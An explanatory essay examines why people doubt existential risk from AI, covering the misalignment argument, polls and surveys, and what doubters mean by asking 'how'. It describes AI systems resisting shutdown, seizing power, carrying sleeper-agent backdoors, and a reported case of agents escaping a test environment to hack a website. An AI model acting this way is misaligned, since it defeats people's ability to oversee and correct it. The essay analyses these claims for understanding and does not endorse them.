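# Why people find it hard to accept existential risk from AI: imagination and the demand for a mechanism

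## The argument for AI risk and the claim about why people reject it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces one part of the idea to Irving John Good, who in 1965 described a machine that could repeatedly improve its own intelligence, and names the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as an influential later treatment. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

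Plenty of people say AI worries them, but many find it hard to accept that it poses an existential risk. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called that risk "very unlikely and speculative". Others ask exactly how a computer program would kill everyone, and stop considering the risk when they don't get a full answer. Some worried people reply that nobody needs to know how a tiger or a gun kills before fearing it, so the doubt must come from a failure of imagination. Whether that reply is right depends on what the argument for AI risk claims and what the doubters doubt.

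### What the terms cover

Writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the debate is about that. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives. The definition above includes that future if it is permanent. The wider definition is useful for judging doubts because a person may find human extinction absurd but easily believe that machines will end up in charge, and an objection to extinction may not apply to loss of control.

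Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For Yudkowsky and Soares, that work includes inventing technology, plotting strategy and improving the system itself, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book. They fear such future systems, not the chatbots on sale when they wrote. Cappelen and colleagues think the danger may not require superintelligence, because millions of systems of roughly human ability, in control of weapons and large parts of the economy, could be a threat by sheer number.

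Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that only a conscious AI could be dangerous as a common misconception. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces and lays traps, and in that sense "wants" to win, whether or not it feels anything.

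Misuse is a separate route to disaster, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to make, say, a new pathogen. Alignment does not remove this danger because, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, an AI system that faithfully serves its owners will also serve malicious ones. But the question "how, exactly?" is harder to answer for misalignment, because in a misuse story much of the answer is a person with a familiar motive and a familiar weapon.

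### The argument in four steps

Versions of the misalignment argument differ in length and wording, but most of them come down to this:

1. People build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. The aims of those systems differ from human aims.
3. The systems gain the power to act on their aims.
4. Humans cannot stop them.

If all four hold, humanity loses control of its future and may die out.

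Proponents expect people to build such systems because people are trying to. Many AI labs say they aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the firm that succeeds stands to make a lot of money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that no law of physics limits high intelligence to brains, and that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons once seemed out of reach too. Progress may also speed up through the self-improvement Good described, since once AI systems can do AI research, each advance may bring the next one sooner.

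An AI system's aims might differ from what people want for two reasons. One is that people are bad at stating what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and found he could not eat. The other is that engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and nobody can read off from those numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction and produced creatures that crave ice cream. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which sets out the standard argument to look for holes in it, describes a system whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. Such a system might serve the company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly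 harm everybody else, so its good service early on would be little evidence of its aims.

The step from odd aims to power rests on an idea that Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its objective unaltered would help a system whatever its ultimate goal. Grace gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. Humans own property and use up resources, so a system with no ill will towards them could still have a reason to take what they have. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes this point in terms of property rights. The argument also requires the system to be able to gain power, for example by breaking into critical computer systems and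 using them as bargaining leverage.

When people notice that a system is doing the wrong thing, they may try to switch it off or change its goals. A system that has a reason to stay on would also have a reason to resist, and if it plans much better than its operators, it would see the attempt coming. In Grace's outline, the destruction could be rapid, or machines could gradually accumulate resources until they are in control. *An International Agreement* adds that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

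Speakers often shorten this argument in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs speakers' chains of reasoning and finds that some go straight from an intelligence gap to a loss of control, without addressing the AI's aims. A listener who has heard only the short version has good reason to ask for the missing step.

The argument can also fail at any step. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. In two of them, step 1 fails, either because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. In another, step 2 fails, at least in the form that matters, because the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the last, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems before they can destroy humanity. Kraus thinks nobody has yet settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned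 system would win, or how the world will have changed by the time anyone builds one.

Proponents also differ in what they conclude. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone dies. Chappell (2026) makes a much weaker claim in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, arguing that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that this is enough to warrant urgent research and precaution. Rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction does not refute Chappell's argument.

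### Mechanism, track record and testimony

The four steps include an ability, a motive and a lack of defence, but no weapon and no chain of causes leading from a running program to dead people. That chain is the mechanism, and people demand a mechanism when they refuse to believe in a threat until someone has spelled out the chain. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares evidently do this often, since *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists questions such as how AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. Proponents tend to reply that nobody can predict the exact course of events but that the outcome would be incompatible with human life. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this combination as typical of the school. Yudkowsky and Soares do devote three chapters to a scenario, a specific step-by-step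 story of a takeover, but they offer it to make the threat concrete, and their case does not depend on events going that way.

Understanding a mechanism is only one reason people believe in a hazard or a remedy. Someone who sees a heavy flowerpot half over the edge of a balcony avoids the pavement below, even though that pot has never fallen on anyone, because they can follow every stage of what would happen. Most people who take a headache pill have no idea what it does in the body, but they trust it because it has a track record of working for them and many others. If a gas fitter says not to light the boiler, a sensible householder relies on that testimony and leaves it alone, without understanding the fault or having seen a boiler explode.

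Nobody has experience with superintelligence comparable to a gas fitter's experience with boilers, so belief in the danger has to draw on general argument, an account of the mechanism, or testimony. Commenters on Chappell's post disagreed about how much weight testimony deserves. One insisted on judging arguments rather than the people who make them. Another replied that anyone can misjudge an argument, so the views of credible people should shift one's confidence somewhat even when their reasons fail to convince. A third accepted deference to climate scientists but asked whether believers in imminent superintelligence form a similar expert community.

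Cappelen and colleagues try to reverse the demand for a mechanism by asking the sceptic to explain how humanity survives. They argue that survival stories can be as speculative as stories of destruction. Their demand seems fair to someone who is confident that all will be well, but it is less fair to someone who has not been given enough reason to believe in the danger.

### Two theses about the doubters

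The reply about tigers and guns runs together two theses, and either could be true without the other.

- The imagination thesis: people doubt that AI could end humanity because they cannot imagine it happening.
- The double-standard thesis: people demand a mechanism for AI that they do not demand for animals or weapons.

The imagination thesis is a psychological claim, and the campaign group PauseAI holds a similar view. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* argues that people instinctively fear heights and big animals with sharp teeth, that a superintelligence triggers none of these fears, and that nobody can see an extinction before it is too late. But PauseAI also says that most of what people know about existential risk comes from fiction. Someone who has watched a dozen films about murderous robots already has plenty of images to draw on. "Cannot imagine it" may therefore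 mean either that no picture comes to mind or that the picture feels like a film, and these two problems would need different remedies.

To establish the double-standard thesis, one has to show both that people demand a fuller explanation of how AI could harm them than of how a tiger could, and that no relevant difference between the two justifies the extra demand. That demand also need not come from a weak imagination. An engineer might picture an AI takeover in detail and still want to know how one particular stage would work.

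### Cause, justification and truth

The most common mistake in arguments about people who doubt AI risk is to confuse what causes their doubt, whether the doubt is justified, and whether the risk is real.

Suppose a woman hears the fire alarm in her block of flats, decides that nothing is burning and stays in bed. She doubts the alarm because she is tired and the stairwell is cold. Her doubt is still reasonable, because the alarm has gone off every week for a year without a fire, whether or not that record influenced her. But tonight a kitchen on the second floor is on fire, so her doubt is mistaken even though it is reasonable. Tiredness would have been a poor reason to stay in bed even if the alarm had been false.

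PauseAI attributes disbelief in AI risk to denial, discomfort with ideas that clash with what people already think, and the wish to believe that humans are special. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport gives a psychological explanation for belief in the risk. He writes that the rationalists, an intellectual community that took up the subject early, had thought about rogue AI for so long that when anything suddenly seemed possible, they latched onto the belief that events had proved them right. Both accounts could be correct, but neither helps determine whether a superintelligence would have aims of its own or whether people could switch it off.

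A charge of self-deception is convincing when we know the facts. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, among scientists who deluded themselves that something dangerous was safe. This is easy to accept because anyone can now look up what lead does to the body. Without that knowledge, the charge would be a guess about his state of mind.

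The causes of people's beliefs do matter when we weigh their testimony. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who came late to these worries, said in an interview quoted by PauseAI that it is hard on the ego to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous, and that he had not wanted to think about it too much. If so, his earlier calm was weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning, if Newport is right about the rationalists, their alarm is weaker evidence of danger than we would expect from their numbers, though neither case affects whether the argument's four steps are true.

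This suggests an order for judging a doubt, including one's own. The first question is whether the person doubts extinction or loss of control, whether they doubt it will happen soon or at all, and which of the four steps they doubt. The second is what they mean by "how", since someone who wants a weapon named is asking for something different from someone who cannot see why a program would turn on anyone. The third is how their demand compares with what people accept about tigers and guns, and how far, if at all, a missing mechanism should lower the probability. The fourth is whether the ease or difficulty of picturing the event has pushed the estimate up or down, and how much a detailed scenario should move it. Motives such as denial, group loyalty or money can wait until after these questions, for believers as much as for doubters, because people who start with motives have usually already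 decided who is wrong. What changes people's minds comes last, since a method that persuades people can persuade them of something false.

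## Find out who doubts, and what exactly they doubt

The imagination thesis is meant to explain why some people do not accept the risk. Depending on the poll, those people make up about a quarter, two-thirds or half of American adults. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, only 33% told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that they saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A year earlier, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

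### Four things a doubter may lack

Someone who "doesn't accept" a risk may think it is impossible, think it is possible but unlikely, believe in it without feeling afraid, or feel afraid and do nothing.

Accepting that a danger is possible, thinking it likely, fearing it and preparing for it often don't go together. A woman in San Francisco may agree that a major earthquake could strike, and even think one quite likely in her lifetime, but not worry about it and never bolt her bookcase to the wall. Her neighbour may think the danger exaggerated but have bolted down his furniture because his landlord insisted. A nervous flyer feels very afraid despite knowing that the plane will almost certainly land safely.

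Each of the four needs a different conversation about AI. A person who thinks extinction is impossible must believe that at least one of the argument's four steps cannot happen, and can say which. A person who puts the chance at 2% accepts that all four steps could happen and disagrees only about how likely they are. Someone who believes in the danger but feels nothing may have no mistaken belief to correct, and someone who does nothing may not know what would help.

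### How 73% and 33% can both be right

Two other polls from 2026 help explain the gap. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a survey of registered voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll, conducted by the research firm Public First, in which respondents chose from a scale of risk. All five polls are American.

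| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025; 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% together, after rounding) |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
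| POLITICO/Public First, in The Blaze | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026; adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 9–13, 2026; 2,545 adults | How great the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI is | 33% high risk |

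"Could potentially threaten" covers even unlikely threats. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can say she is somewhat concerned, but she is unlikely to call that a high risk. Suppose that out of a hundred people, 33 think extinction quite likely, 40 think it unlikely but worth worrying about, and 27 dismiss it. Then 73 would say they are concerned when asked Quinnipiac's question, and 33 of the same people would say the risk is high when asked ABC's.

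The headline figures also cover different answers. Quinnipiac's 73% includes both the "very" and the "somewhat" concerned, whereas the ABC figure includes only people who chose "high risk". If we compare only the strongest answers, the gap shrinks from 40 points to five.

The POLITICO poll supports this explanation, because everyone in one sample chose from the whole range of answers. 37% called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, and adding those who saw a moderate risk brings the total to 63%. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report on the same poll, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. So 78% saw at least some risk. A journalist could report a minority, a majority or a large majority from that one poll, and the three totals are not far from the ABC, Yahoo and Quinnipiac figures.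 Most of the gap between 73% and 33% probably comes from where the pollsters set the threshold, and little of it from a change of opinion within a few weeks.

Other details of a question can also affect the answers. The ABC pollsters asked about extinction along with other risks, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Extinction may look more remote next to something that already happens than it would on its own. YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Anyone worried that AI will end humanity should share this concern, since AI is a technology. Yet the figure is far below Quinnipiac's 73%, which suggests that people respond very differently to "will cause" and "could potentially threaten", though the polls' timing may explain some of the difference.

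Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is also about twice The Argument's 27%, although both figures measure what people think is likely. The Yahoo/YouGov results have no "not sure" category for this question, so people without a view had to choose a side. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", and some respondents may have pictured a ruined society with survivors.

In polls, roughly one American adult in ten rejects the risk outright, far fewer than the headline figures might suggest. In the POLITICO poll, 7% saw no risk, while 14% told Yahoo/YouGov that the destruction of humanity was "not likely at all" and 11% told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all. The premise that most people cannot accept even the possibility is therefore wrong, at least in the United States. It is more accurate as a claim about probability, since only a minority see a high or significant risk.

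Even so, people can believe that AI could end humanity without accepting the argument about misalignment. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33% who chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus may be among the 73% and still find it absurd that a program would turn on anyone. Others accept a loss of control but not extinction. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control, ten points more than the share who thought it would destroy humanity.

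### What AI researchers think

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers gave widely reported estimates of the probability that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers.

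"Experts say 5%" is a poor summary of a spread that wide. Half of those who answered gave the end of humanity a chance of 5% or more, which is high for such an outcome, but some gave zero. Wording mattered here too, as between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the organisers asked. Kauk also notes that the estimates of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, differ roughly tenfold. The researchers answered in 2023, before AI systems became much more capable, and might answer differently today.

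The people who answered the survey may also differ from those who did not. About 20,000 people were invited and 2,778 took part, or roughly one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics declined as he did, the published averages are too high.

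The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme case of self-selection, and is unlikely to be typical of any other group. Before the speakers began, the audience answered a question nearly identical to the one the researchers had been asked. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference to who chose to attend, the gap of more than two years between the surveys, some changes in wording, and the use of answer bands instead of exact numbers.

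In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. In June and July 2024 they asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses, a response rate of 7.6%. Of the answers to that question, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. They see this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate.

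It is good evidence of what researchers put first, but not of what they think probable. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still write "misinformation" because she sees it every day. The answers also fell into about 50 categories, and even the most common, malicious use, got only 10.6%, which doesn't mean that the other 89% think malicious use unlikely.

Some surveys ask for a conditional probability, which can make a doubter look like a believer. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated how likely humanity was to go extinct or lose much of its power if it developed very advanced AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will ever build such an AI, and a 50% chance of disaster if someone does. She would answer 50%, but her overall probability of disaster by this route is only 10%. Her doubt is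 about step 1 of the argument, so stories of how an AI could kill people would not remove it.

### Who is most doubtful

Among researchers, doubt about existential risk goes together with doubt about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their respondents thought AGI inevitable and 24% did not. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were far more likely to worry about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold that view and still expect another route to very capable AI to succeed.

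*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least about them are the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading more might make them worry, but the same pattern could appear even if reading changed nobody's mind, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, and those who find it silly stop early.

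The public divides partly by party. In two polls, Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats, though many were still alarmed. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. In the POLITICO poll, 17% on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but more people on the left saw a "significant" risk (26%, against 17% on the right).

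Working in technology seems to make people more likely to have an opinion about existential risk, whether doubtful or concerned. In YouGov's survey, 51% of those who had ever worked in the industry were unconcerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 45% of all adults. The share who were concerned was also slightly higher, at 43% against 41%, and far fewer had no opinion.

### Why believers carry on as normal

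AI does not dominate elections, even though many voters think it will probably wipe out humanity. In the survey for The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, about 2% did both. So most of those who ranked AI near the top must have done so for some other reason, such as jobs.

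AI also doesn't seem to come readily to mind as a threat. Rethink Priorities, a research group, describes an earlier survey in which people listed threats in their own words, and only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, and the warnings of September 2026 may have changed those figures. Still, people can agree with a pollster's statement about a risk they haven't thought about recently.

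SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, argues that people who really believed this would act on it, and points out that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest specifically about AI safety. The comparison is weak because the march was in London, while the essay's main evidence of belief comes from Americans. The essay also cites the absence of AI from Gallup's list of national worries, but Gallup asked people to rate a fixed set of topics that did not include AI.

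There is better evidence that some of these beliefs are shallow. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24% must have said both. It seems more likely that many respondents judged each statement separately and ticked what sounded plausible than that they had reconciled the two. Reconciling them is possible, since people also fail to control viruses, which have no intelligence.

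A firm believer may also have good reasons to carry on as normal. She may expect the catastrophe in eighty years, doubt that a march would help, or have a sick child and no time for politics. Using a chatbot does not show that she is insincere either. A doctor who believes overuse of antibiotics is breeding dangerous bacteria will still take them for pneumonia, because his own course of tablets hardly affects the problem and helps him a lot.

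People inside AI companies who hold similar beliefs about the risk can act in opposite ways. As SmarterArticles recounts, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Someone who knew only that Hubinger worked at Anthropic would have taken him for a sceptic.

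People are more willing to support action by others than to act themselves. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents give up nothing by saying this, so it cannot prove deep conviction, but it is evidence against the idea that they secretly think the danger is nonsense. The gap between belief and action shows that the belief has little influence on how most people vote or spend their time. We can't infer from the gap alone whether they believe what they said, or whether they can imagine it happening.

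### Low probabilities and ticked boxes

People worried about AI often mistake a low probability for denial. Melanie Mitchell called existential risk very unlikely, not impossible, so someone who replies by explaining that extinction could happen is arguing for something she has not denied. It would be more useful to ask roughly how unlikely she thinks it is, and which step of the argument makes her think so. If she says 2%, the disagreement may be about whether 2% is enough to justify slowing down a useful technology, rather than about imagination.

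The opposite mistake is to treat everyone who answers "somewhat likely" as an ally. An activist who tells a politician that half the country expects AI to destroy humanity may find that hardly any of those people will write a letter. The figure is real, but it includes people who had never considered the question, people who were thinking of terrorists, and people who meant some time in the next thousand years.

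Most of this confusion disappears if you ask doubters for a rough probability and a date, and ask whether they have in mind a disaster that people cause by using AI or one in which an AI system acts against its makers. Someone who says "that will never happen" but offers one in fifty when pressed for a number may agree with Chappell's case for precaution.

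## Sort the demand: what people mean when they ask how

Many people who think extinction unlikely say it is because nobody has told them how it would happen. But they don't all want to know the same thing. "How would AI kill us?" can be a question about any of these:

- Motive: why would an AI system do something so harmful?
- Power: how would a program on a computer come to control anything important?
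- Physical means: what would people die of?
- Inner workings: what happens inside the system that would lead it to act this way?

A good answer to one of these questions usually leaves the others open. If someone explains why a system might seek more electricity, we still don't know how it would take over a power station.

### What would count as an answer

An answer to the question about motive has to explain where harmful aims would come from without assuming malice. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives the usual answer, misalignment combined with instrumental convergence. This answer doesn't need to specify a weapon, but it does need to give a reason to expect a large conflict, because a system with slightly odd aims might only be annoying. In cases of misuse, the harmful aims come from people. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's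 end* reports that many AI researchers see misuse as the main danger.

The question about power is how a program could act on the world, for example through money, machinery or people willing to help. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that many users can't imagine a "chatbot killing us", and replies that an AI would not need a robot body if it broke into a computer that already controlled something physical. People might also give an AI control because it does the work more cheaply, in which case it would not have to break in.

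The demand in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (Archer, 2026) is purely for physical means. Archer assumes that an AI goes rogue, becomes vastly smarter than people and decides to kill all eight billion of them, then asks how it would do it. He distinguishes between ending civilisation and killing everyone, which makes the question much harder to answer. A virus that killed 90% of humanity would leave 800 million people alive, so anyone who proposes a virus also has to explain how the survivors would die. His question doesn't arise for a permanent loss of control, which need not kill anyone.

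An AI may lack the power to use a given physical means of killing people. Nuclear war could kill a great many people, but Gulf News cites a 2025 RAND report that concluded AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. The report also warned that this could change if militaries brought AI into launch decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. So someone who answers "nuclear war" has named a cause of death but still has to explain how the AI would start the war.

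Replies often stray from the question. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a repost of a newspaper's exchange with readers, one reader asked how AI would "actually kill me" and suggested nuclear war, a breakdown of society or a virus. A journalist replied that inventing deadly viruses was never the main obstacle to bioweapon attacks, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to kill vast numbers of people in Tokyo with botulism and anthrax. This was relevant because it gave a reason to doubt one of the reader's suggestions. But she then suggested paying more attention to the people and companies in charge of AI, which may be good advice but doesn't explain how AI would kill the reader.

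The question about inner workings is the hardest to answer. A full answer would let someone examine a model's internals and predict how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation, which nobody can do yet. Doubters may therefore dismiss claims of danger as guesswork, as worried people may dismiss claims of safety.

Tom's Guide describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger set off unwanted behaviour. Standard safety training did not reliably remove that behaviour. This is good evidence that a model can behave well in tests and still have hidden harmful behaviour, but it is not evidence that such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers trained it in.

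### How much of an answer people want

The weakest demand is for one possible route, a story that could happen as far as anyone knows. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer who had lived through decades of warnings about nuclear war and climate change asked an AI how AI could plausibly cause human extinction. He found some of its ideas "scarily plausible". In one, a superintelligence told to stop war seizes biological laboratories and ends humanity, because that is certain to end war. He came away less sceptical but still unconvinced.

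Describing one possible route is enough to refute the claim that AI could not end humanity, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely, because people can invent a possible route to almost anything. A quarrel over fishing rights could end in nuclear war, for example, but few people would worry about such a quarrel.

A stronger demand is for a complete route from today's systems. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, his reply to the warnings of September 2026, Newport doubts step 1 of the argument. He objects that the labs skip the stage in which today's language models turn into something far more capable. The labs say the models will program better versions of themselves, but he calls this a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid the technical details.

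A columnist in the Cyprus Mail (2026) also wanted a complete route. He thought it unfair to claim a 10% chance of destruction "without a clear analysis of the steps", so he asked ChatGPT whether it could destroy humanity. It replied that it had no desires or survival instincts, then listed loss of control, manipulation and help with weapons as dangers. He found this "detailed and compelling", but the list doesn't explain how one danger leads to the next, as an analysis of steps would.

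Some people who have read a good deal about AI risk make the same complaint. *Set Sail For Fail?* reports plenty of writing on what AGI is, when it might arrive and why it might not do what people tell it to, but little on which specific scenarios lead to catastrophe. Writers often asserted that catastrophe would follow, pointing to abilities such as advanced nanotechnology. In *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant found it "remarkable" how little the most worried people said about concrete mechanisms.

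A doubter who asks for a "complete route" may want a plausible account of every stage, or may want to know which stages will actually occur. The first request is reasonable. An engineer can explain how an earthquake brings down a bridge, from the slipping fault to the cracking piers, without knowing which bridge will fall or when. People rarely ask for the second kind of knowledge about other dangers. The stock reply that you can't predict the moves by which a chess champion will beat you addresses this second request.

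The strongest demand is for a quantitative model that yields a probability and whose parts have been tested against data. The economist Tyler Cowen has called for a model of this general kind. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the writer asks where AI researchers get the probabilities they exchange, and says they are putting numbers on things they have no framework for. Epidemiologists can test a model of a new flu against earlier outbreaks, but there are no earlier superintelligences to test a model against. Someone who won't believe in the danger without a tested model is therefore asking for something nobody can provide in advance, though it is still fair to ask a person who says "27%" why it isn't 5%.

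### Jacob Coxon and the question he could not answer

In September 2026, a very large audience heard the warning about AI and asked how it would happen. On 8 September, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had studied mathematics and then spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views after two days, and Tom's Guide later put the figure at 164.8 million.

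In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he named no physical means by which people would die, but he predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 and that he feared self-improving systems might refuse orders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. On CNN he told Anderson Cooper that AI making itself more intelligent scared him most, according to a post from the programme quoted in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026).

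Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and a former colleague of Coxon's, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. His reply made it more credible that people inside the labs were afraid, and it suggested that nobody could yet guarantee a superintelligence's aims. But it didn't explain what a hostile system would do.

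Forlini thinks Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The incident is useful evidence about AI's power, because the agents got into computers their makers had not meant them to reach, but it is weaker evidence about motive. The journalist who answered the newspaper reader argued that the agents were trying to pass a test, as people had told them to. A worried person could reply that this is just what they expect an AI to do, pursue an assigned goal by harmful means. Neither interpretation explains how an AI would go from hacking a website to killing the population.

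Later that month Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how the end would come. Gulf News quotes him as writing that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". "Convey" suggests that he had scenarios in mind and found them hard to explain to people outside the field. A doubter might suspect that he had none that would be convincing once written down. The remark is consistent with both readings. Saying that the public lacks imagination doesn't help much when the person giving the warning struggles to describe the scenario himself.

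In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, defends Coxon against false claims about his career and thinks Coxon is well placed to say what people at the labs believe. But Marcus sees less reason to trust people at these companies on subjects outside their technical field. Someone who trains language models knows a lot about how fast they improve, but may know no more than a layperson about how epidemics spread or armies fight.

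Other critics called Coxon vague but weren't asking for a mechanism. Forlini wanted examples of reckless decisions, projects that someone could shut down and laws that might help. Even the most convincing extinction scenario wouldn't have shown Forlini what to do about it. The journalist Taylor Lorenz wanted "actual proof and receipts" of negligence. Incriminating emails might have satisfied both of them, but Archer still wouldn't have known how eight billion people would die.

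### The sceptics of 2023

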